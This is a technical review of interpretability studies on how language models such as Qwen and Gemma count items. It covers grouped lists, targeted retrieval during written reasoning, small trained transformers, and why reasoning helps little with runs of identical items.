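Suppose bars divide a list into groups of three, four and five apples. Qwen2.5-7B writes 3, 4 and 5 for the groups, then 12 for the total. To find out where these numbers come from, Hasani and colleagues used CountScope, the method from their earlier study that moves a token's activations into a short counting prompt and reads the model's answer. The internal count restarts after each bar, so the last comma of the second group encodes 4, just as the last comma of an undivided list encodes its total.

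When the model writes the 4, attention in layers 19 to 23 is strongest on the last item and last comma of the second group. When it writes the 12, the same layers attend to the numbers 3, 4 and 5 in its own text and hardly to the apples. Blocking single heads showed that these two steps depend on different heads. Head 13 in layer 22 matters most for bringing a group's count into the text, and head 1 in the same layer matters most for the final sum.

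Zeroing the last item and comma of a group makes the model much less likely to write that group's size. As with undivided lists, this is weak evidence for a stored count, because the edit also removes an item.

The best causal evidence comes from swapping activations between two answers. In one example, the model has written 7, 4 and 8 for one list and 5, 6 and 3 for another, so the sums are 19 and 14. The researchers swap the activations at the second number and the two tokens before it, in layers 18 to 24. The text still contains a 4 in the first answer and a 6 in the second, but the sums change to 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds the values in these activations. On average over many pairs, the model's predictions followed the swapped values.

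The swap doesn't show whether the written number alone is enough. The swapped activations may contain both the meaning of the digit and a count copied from the apples. Changing the 4 to a 6 in the text, without swapping any activations, would separate the two. If the answer followed the altered digit, the model would be relying on the text.

Most wrong totals come from miscounting the groups rather than from adding the counts. GPT-4o got the group counts right in 89% of cases and then always added them correctly. Qwen2.5-7B got the group counts right in 53% of cases and added them correctly in 86% of those.

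Hasani and colleagues conclude that, in principle, the method removes any fixed upper bound on the count. Accuracy still falls with length, because every group is another chance to make a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with bars and steps drops from 95% for 11 to 20 items to 24% for 41 to 50. If groups have 7.5 items on average and all errors come from the groups, this corresponds to about 98% accuracy per group on the shortest lists and 79% on the longest. So the groups themselves seem to get harder when there are more of them, although they stay the same size. (Some of the decline may come from adding more numbers.)

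### Finding the items one at a time

In these experiments, the researchers divided the list for the model. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead have the model find the items itself. They scatter sentences, each giving a city's score in an audit, through a long text made of essays and ask how many of these sentences there are. They compare twelve models, or pairs of closely related models, with and without written reasoning.

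In texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning falls from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Averaged over all numbers of records and text lengths up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raises accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

The attention patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B suggest why. Without reasoning, some heads at the answer position spread their attention over all the records, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. With reasoning, the model lists the cities in order, and just before it writes each one, some heads attend mainly to the next record, which the paper calls targeted retrieval. In one of Qwen's heads, about 90% of the attention on records is on the correct one.

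They then tested which text the final answer depends on. Zeroing the activations of the original records after the model had listed them left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the activations of the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. This is strong evidence that the models take the total from their own list.

Another experiment tests whether the model keeps a counter as it writes. The researchers used lists without numbers, so that the model couldn't read its progress from the text. They replaced the activations of one listed city with those of the next city in the list. If the activations contain the model's progress, the model should skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers wrote back the original activations instead, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice.

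But the model could skip a record in this way without keeping a count. The replaced activations also identify a city, so a head could attend to the record that follows Beijing. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch transfers the record's content together with any count. With an unnumbered list, the model also still has to do some counting at the end, though ten cities in a row are easier to count than ten sentences spread over a long text.

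### Two small networks and the length of the written list

To see whether the same difference arises from training alone, Shan and colleagues trained two small four-layer transformers. Each network receives 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare and must count how often three target characters occur, with totals from 1 to 10. One network answers directly, while the other first writes out every match in order, with a separator before each one and no numbers.

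| | Direct answer | Written list first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 95% |
| Total decoded at the answer position | 24% | 99% |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 10% | 10% |

The decoding result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could get the total right by reading only the length of the written list. Each match adds two tokens to the list, so with $N$ matches the answer comes $2N$ tokens later than after an empty list. In the other network, the answer always comes at the same position, so this cue isn't available. Shan and colleagues point out the problem for the running index, the number of matches written so far, but it applies equally to the total.

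The classifier also benefited from correct lists supplied by the researchers. After 400 of 10,000 training steps, it recovered the total in every test case, although the network wrote the right list in only 2% of cases and gave the right total in 12%. So high decoding accuracy doesn't show that the network can find the matches.

The running index was much harder to decode, with 15% to 34% accuracy depending on the layer, even though it has the same relation to length. The network may work out the total from the finished list instead of keeping a precise count while it writes. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the running index was decodable with 98% accuracy in lists where the model numbered its items, and with 69% accuracy in a separate test with unnumbered lists.

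Ablations suggest that the small network uses the input to write the list, then uses the list to produce the final answer. Zeroing the target characters in the input reduced accuracy on the next character from 96% to 21%, but did not reduce the accuracy of the final answer once the list was complete. Zeroing the list reduced the accuracy of the final answer from 95% to 59%. This is still far above chance, perhaps because the zeroed tokens keep their positions, so the network can still use the list's length.

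One could remove this cue by training the network to write a random number of filler tokens after each match, like the "void" tokens in Grant and colleagues' sequences, and then testing the classifier on lists of the same length. This would also test whether the network itself relies on length to answer. The original comparison is also worth repeating, because it used only one training run of each kind.

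### Giving every letter the same weight

A correct count gives every matching item the same weight, wherever it occurs. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) use this property to examine how seven models deviate from correct counting. They show a model one letter per turn of a conversation, then ask which of two target letters occurred more often. The standard condition has 40 letters, about 22 of one kind and 18 of the other.

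They set $x_i = 1$ if letter $i$ is the first target, $-1$ if it is the second, and 0 otherwise. Then they fit the model's final preference $y$, the difference between its scores for the two answers, with a regression:

$$y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Tx_T + \text{error}.$$

If the preference depends on the count, all the weights $w_i$ should be equal. Unequal weights can reverse the answer. For the letters A, A, A, B, B, a model that gives the last two letters twice the weight of the others gets 3 for A and 4 for B.

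Without reasoning, the models gave the last few letters much more weight than the rest and gave the middle letters very little. Their predictions were about as good as guessing. With reasoning, their predictions were much better, and they weighted the letters nearly equally.

In the four models where Xue and colleagues measured attention, the final position attended mainly to the first and last letters in both conditions. The more even weighting must therefore arise earlier, while the reasoning model is writing, rather than from equal attention to all the letters when it answers. In the examples the researchers examined, the model went through the letters again, wrote down intermediate counts, and later attended to those counts. The number of reasoning tokens grew strongly with the number of letters, as we would expect from recounting, and depended less on how close the two counts were.

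Xue and colleagues infer that reasoning constructs a count that the model didn't have before. The weights don't establish this, because they only measure how the input affects the answer. The model could represent the difference accurately in its activations at the last letter but fail to use it, as models may do with repeated words. Probing for the difference before the reasoning starts would help test their inference. If the probe found an accurate count, we would still need an intervention to tell whether the reasoning used that count or built a new one.

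### Identical items and the limits of a written note

These studies suggest that reasoning should let models count much further. Dai and Fan tested 77 models on long strings of identical items, with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

A shortage of tokens explains little of this. Sixteen of the reasoning models had used up their allowance. Raising it fourfold increased their capacity by a median of a dozen items, but the median change across all pairs only rose from zero to one. (Ten of the sixteen still ran into the limit.)

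Models differed widely around the median. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's capacity rose from 12 items to at least 70. Among the six open-weight models whose internals Dai and Fan studied, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, but lowered it by 40% in a third, which recounted in groups until it ran out of tokens.

Reasoning helped much more consistently when models had to track four objects as they swapped places. Twelve of thirteen models could follow longer sequences of swaps with reasoning, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting. This is hard to explain if depth is the main limit on counting, because reasoning gives the model extra passes through its layers in both tasks.

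Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can find the place it refers to. After swap 12, a model can write down where each object is and continue with swap 13, but in a row of a's, the 41st looks the same as the 40th and the 42nd.

The attention head's query has to match the key of the 41st item better than those of its neighbours. In Shan and colleagues' task, the query can contain the name of the last city. In a row of identical items, the keys can differ only by position or by a running count that the model has already computed at each item. If the head relies on that count, the note works only as far as the model can count without writing. Reasoning would then fail at about the same length as a direct answer, which would explain a median change of zero. Dai and Fan instead suggest that reasoning uses a different mechanism with its own limit. This fits the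 large gains and losses in individual models better but makes the median harder to explain.

The experiments with groups are consistent with the need for landmarks, since written steps helped most models only when the list contained bars. But the bars may also help because they restart the internal count. Because the bars are identical, the model has to find the fifth part of the list to count the fifth group. This is a small counting problem, and it may be why the groups get harder to count as their number grows. Hasani and colleagues also tested a format with a label such as "part5" in front of each group. For 31 to 40 items, the labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38% to 64%, as this explanation predicts.

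The main problem for the explanation is that the two models in Dai and Fan's copying test could copy longer runs of identical items than they could count. To stop at the right place, a model must somehow keep track of how far it has got. If it could write a number next to each item as it copied, it could count runs just as long.

Numbering may interfere with copying, however. In a plain copy, each item comes a fixed number of tokens after its original, so an attention head could find the next item by distance alone. Adding numbers to the copy makes this distance grow with every item. Researchers could keep the distance fixed by putting a filler word before each item in the original list, provided that each number takes one token. If models then numbered long lists correctly but failed without the filler, the problem would be finding the next item, not updating the count.

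A more direct test would give the same models lists of equal length made of either identical or different words, with reasoning on and off. The different words should be in random order, so that they serve as landmarks without revealing the total. If Dai and Fan are right, reasoning should raise the limit much more for lists of different words than for lists of identical ones. Shan and colleagues' results with cities suggest this, but their task also requires finding the records in a long text, so it isn't a matched comparison.

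Activation patching could also test this explanation. When Dai and Fan transplanted the state of an object-tracking history in gemma-4-26b, reasoning undid the change in 38 of 39 cases, because the model worked out the locations again from the text. A similar experiment on counting would transplant the activations of the last few a's and then let the model reason. If the model can't recount identical items from the text, its answer should still follow the transplanted count.
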